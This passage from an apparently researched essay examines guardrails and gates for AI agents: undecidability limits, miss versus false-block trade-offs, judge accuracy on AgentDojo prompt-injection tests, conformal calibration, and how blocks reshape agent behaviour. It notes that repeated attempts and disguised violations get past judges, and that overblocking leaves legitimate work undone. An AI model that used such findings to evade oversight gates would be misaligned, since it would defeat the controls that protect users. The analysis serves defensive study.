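Caps avoid this difficulty because their counters only go up. With a cap of $500, a checker can treat every total above $500 as the same case, which leaves a finite number of cases. The recipients' totals don't affect one another, so the checker can follow a single imaginary recipient even if the assistant pays thousands of people. For revocation, the checker only needs to record whether it has happened. Ray proves that a checker can always reach an answer for rule sets built from parts like these, including rate limits and rules that require a login before access. In the worst case, though, it may take very long. The problem can also become undecidable again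 if the rule language can compare one running total with another, as in "refunds may not exceed payments".

Undecidability also limits guardrails that inspect text. *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (Amer, Kinczel and Long, 2026) proves that, for a model that could produce any text, a program can block every forbidden output and pass every permitted one only if some algorithm can decide which outputs are forbidden. No such algorithm exists for a rule such as "never write code that deletes the customer database when somebody runs it", because the deletion might come after a calculation that never ends. A guardrail that blocked all the dangerous code would also have to block infinitely many harmless programs. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (2026) has a similar result for agents' tool calls. If no algorithm can decide whether calls meet a contract's conditions, any safe gate that always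 reaches a decision must reject some acceptable call.

A monitor that checks each action as the code runs doesn't have this problem, because it can block the command that would delete the database when the code issues it. This is a good argument for putting controls where actions take effect, as sandboxes and gates do, instead of trying to predict what the code will do by reading it.

The proofs don't show how often a guardrail would be wrong in practice. The infinitely many texts it misclassifies could all be ones that nobody writes, and Amer and colleagues state that their results set no minimum for the average error rate. Exact rules may also cover more than these limits suggest. *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (2026) found that ordinary programmed rules could enforce 74% of the security and safety requirements in three agent benchmarks, often by checking a tool's inputs.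 The researchers themselves classified which requirements such rules could enforce, and a language model had written one of the policies, so the share in a real company could be different.

### The trade-off between misses and false blocks

The rule on personal data needs a judge, which usually gives each email a risk score. The gate blocks every email that scores above a chosen threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more violations but blocks more permitted emails.

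Suppose a judge gives only three scores, with these invented frequencies:

| Score | Share of violations (%) | Share of permitted emails (%) |
|---|---|---|
| High | 70 | 1 |
| Medium | 25 | 10 |
| Low | 5 | 89 |

If the gate blocks only emails with high scores, it misses 30% of violations and falsely blocks 1% of permitted emails. If it also blocks those with medium scores, it misses 5% and falsely blocks 11%. If it blocks a random half of the medium-scoring emails, it misses 17.5% and falsely blocks 6%. These pairs of error rates are points on the judge's trade-off curve.

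No program that uses only the score can do better than this curve, because it can only choose what share of emails to block at each score. Blocking high scores catches 70% of violations and wrongly blocks 1% of permitted emails, a ratio of 70 to 1. The ratio is 2.5 to 1 for medium scores and about 0.06 to 1 for low ones. The gate should therefore block high scores first, then medium, then low, since any other order leads to more false blocks for the same number of misses. This result is known as the Neyman–Pearson lemma.

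The same reasoning applies to the email itself. A better judge may get more out of the text, but no judge, vote among judges or other wrapper can beat the best possible use of it. To go further, the gate needs information beyond the text, such as who the recipient is or whether the user asked for the message.

Ray tested the value of one such fact, the source of an instruction, using 123 tool calls from the AgentDojo attack benchmark. Each call appeared twice with identical wording, once as a request from the user and once as a request in a tool's output. A judge that saw only the call would have to guess and would score 50%. When judges also saw the source, a 7-billion-parameter model rated the unauthorised version as riskier 96.7% of the time, counting ties as half. A 3-billion-parameter model scored 56.1%, and a half-billion-parameter model still scored 50%. Extra information makes better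 judgments possible, but a weak judge may not be able to use it.

Most alarms are false when violations are rare, as with monitors that read a model's reasoning. If ten of an agent's 10,000 calls are violations, a judge that misses 5% of violations and blocks 2% of permitted calls will block, on average, 9.5 violations and about 200 permitted calls.

False blocks add up over a run, as a probe's false alarms do. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one in 50 permitted steps is

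$$1 - 0.98^{50} \approx 0.64.$$

To bring that down to 10%, the false-block rate would have to fall to about 0.2% per step, and a judge with the same information would normally miss more violations as a result. Misses also accumulate over repeated attempts. If they are independent too, an agent that attempts ten violations has a 40% chance of getting at least one past a judge that misses 5% of them.

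### What 23 judges could tell apart

Ray tested 23 judges, including open models, commercial models and models built as guardrails, on the same 132 instructions from AgentDojo, 97 from users and 35 from attackers. Their AUROC for telling the two apart ranged from 0.66 to 0.86, where guessing gives 0.5. Larger models weren't consistently better. After correction for multiple comparisons, none did significantly better than Gemma-2-9B, a fairly small open model from Google that scored 0.81. The test was too small to show that they were equally good, because a typical comparison could reliably detect only differences of about 0.10 or more.

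The judges read only the instructions, without the conversation or the tool calls that would follow, and an attacker's instruction can look harmless without that context. The labels also depended on who had written the instruction, but the prompt asked the judges how risky the action was. The scores are therefore weak evidence of how well these models would judge an agent's actual calls.

### What a statistical certificate promises

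*Conformal calibration* chooses a judge's threshold so that its miss rate comes with a guarantee. A company first collects known violations and has the judge score them. Suppose it has 99 and wants to miss no more than 5% of future violations. It then blocks every action that scores at least as high as the fifth-lowest of the 99 scores.

A new score can fall into any of 100 gaps around the 99 scores, counting the spaces below the lowest and above the highest. If the new violation comes from the same source as the old ones, each gap is equally likely, ignoring ties. Five of the gaps lie below the threshold, so the chance of a miss is 5%. The argument works for any judge, but a poor one gives many violations low scores, so its threshold is low and it blocks many permitted actions.

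Ray applies the method to whole runs by dividing the permitted risk by the number of steps. A 5% risk over 50 steps allows 0.1% per step, which requires at least 999 known violations. With fewer, no threshold meets that limit, so the method blocks everything. A company can avoid the division by calibrating on whole recorded runs, but those runs have to resemble future ones.

The certificate covers the average over future runs and over the samples of violations that the company might have collected. It doesn't cover any particular run, and it doesn't limit false blocks. A gate that blocks every action satisfies the certificate, so Ray says such results should be reported as vacuous.

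This happened often in the 23-judge test. Each half of the data contained only 17 or 18 violations, too few for a 5% target, so all 23 judges blocked everything. At a 10% target, Gemma-2-9B missed 1% of the attackers' instructions but blocked 78% of the users' instructions. At a 20% target, it missed about 14% of the attackers' instructions, but the uncertainty range extended to 26%, so the test couldn't confirm that it had met the target.

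The guarantee also depends on future violations resembling the known ones. It can fail if the company's work changes, or if someone disguises a violation to get past the judge.

### A block changes what comes next

The calculations so far assume that the agent's next action doesn't depend on what the gate does. But an agent usually continues after a block, and may ask the user for help, give up on the task or try another route.

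Ray describes two hypothetical systems that behave identically without a gate, and the judge is equally accurate on both. After a block, the first proposes no further violations, while the second may propose another. No analysis of recordings made without a gate can therefore show how many blocks each system would need to stay safe.

Tests on recorded runs can still be valid for a guardrail that ends the run at the first violation, because nothing happens afterwards. *SafeMCP* (2026) uses recordings to test guardrails that only stop a run, and live runs to test those that change later steps.

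In live tests, what happened after a guardrail blocked an action varied widely. In *Influence Is Not Authority* (2026), a defence blocked 13 actions that the user hadn't authorised, and in 12 of those runs the agent went on to do what the user wanted. The defence also blocked nine authorised actions, and the agent achieved the authorised result in none of those cases. In the version tested, a block could also affect whether the agent's next sensitive action received the usual check. *AgentGuard* (2026) tested learned guardrails on 300 runs of coding agents. In 55 of them, the agent left some harmless work undone after a guardrail intervened, although it could have completed that work independently. Blocks can also raise task success. *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) describes cases where a gate did this by stopping a change that would have made the task impossible to complete.

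Ray also ran a small local agent on AgentDojo, with 949 runs for each of three setups, all of them under attack:

| Gate | Successful attacks | Tasks completed (%) | Calls blocked (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45 | 25.4 | 0 |
| 7-billion-parameter judge | 30 | 24.3 | 12 |
| 3-billion-parameter judge | 4 | 18.0 | 78 |

The smaller judge stopped nearly all the attacks by blocking most of what the agent tried to do. In the office tasks, where no attack succeeded even without a gate, it cut the completion rate from 26.4% to 16.3%. The larger judge's effect on attacks was within chance variation. The two gates also used different thresholds, so the comparison doesn't show that smaller judges are safer.

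A guardrail that scores well on recorded text may not stop many attacks in live runs. Gemma-2-9B had an AUROC of 0.92 on AgentDojo's banking instructions, though there were only 25 of them. Ray then used it as a gate in live banking runs with three thresholds. The strictest blocked 35% of calls and reduced task completion from 41% to 33%, but successful attacks fell only from 12 to 9 out of 144, which could easily be chance.

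In a second experiment, Ray compared 389 runs with and without each gate, matched by task and attack. With the smaller judge, 34 attacks succeeded only without the gate and five succeeded only with it. With the larger judge, the numbers were 29 and 22. Ray takes the attacks that succeeded only with a gate as proof that blocking steered the agent into them.

That is plausible, but the experiment doesn't prove it. Without any gate, the same 389 combinations produced 45 successful attacks in the first experiment and 38 in the second, so some outcomes vary from run to run. A second set of runs without a gate would have shown how many differences to expect from this variation alone. The evidence that the smaller judge reduced attacks overall is much stronger, since 34 against five is too uneven for this variation to explain.

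A gate can benefit from storing its past blocks if they affect the agent's later actions. Ray tested this by calculation in an artificial system with two steps, in which a blocked agent makes a second proposal. That proposal always gets the same score, but it is a violation 60% of the time if the first one scored high and 2% of the time if it scored low. With the total risk held at 5%, a gate that used the stored first score wrongly blocked an average of 0.55 proposals per run. A gate that used only the current score and step wrongly blocked 0.86, and one with a single fixed threshold wrongly blocked 1.14. The system was designed to make memory useful, so these results show that memory can help but not how much it would help a real agent.

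### The rule and what its author meant

A gate can enforce a rule perfectly and still fail to do what the rule's author wanted. The $500 cap allows the assistant to send $500 just before midnight and another $500 just after, or $500 to each of two accounts that belong to the same person. The cap is therefore the wrong rule if the author wanted to limit what a fraudster could take in one night.

The survey *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026) describes a related gap between the safety of single actions, which most systems check, and the safety of a whole task. A rule about individual transfers can't express everything the user wants to avoid, and somebody has to think of the missing cases.

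Rules can also block too much. Suppose the assistant emails eight guests the wrong address and the user revokes its access a minute later. The revocation rule then stops the assistant from sending a correction. Amer and colleagues warn about this in general terms. Blocking more isn't automatically safer, because the blocked message could be a warning or a way to fix a mistake.

Mathematical proofs such as LEANGUARD's don't close this gap, because nobody can prove that a program matches an intention that hasn't been written down. When exact enforcement is impossible, Amer and colleagues recommend that a policy state which errors are acceptable, at what rate and under what conditions, and who reviews them.

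Even a rule that can be enforced exactly needs review, because it may leave out a condition that matters. Suppose a gate requires a confirmed booking before the dinner agent can cancel the old table. If the new restaurant confirms a table for six, the gate allows the cancellation even though the party is eight. The rule's author can add a check for party size, but only after noticing that it is missing.
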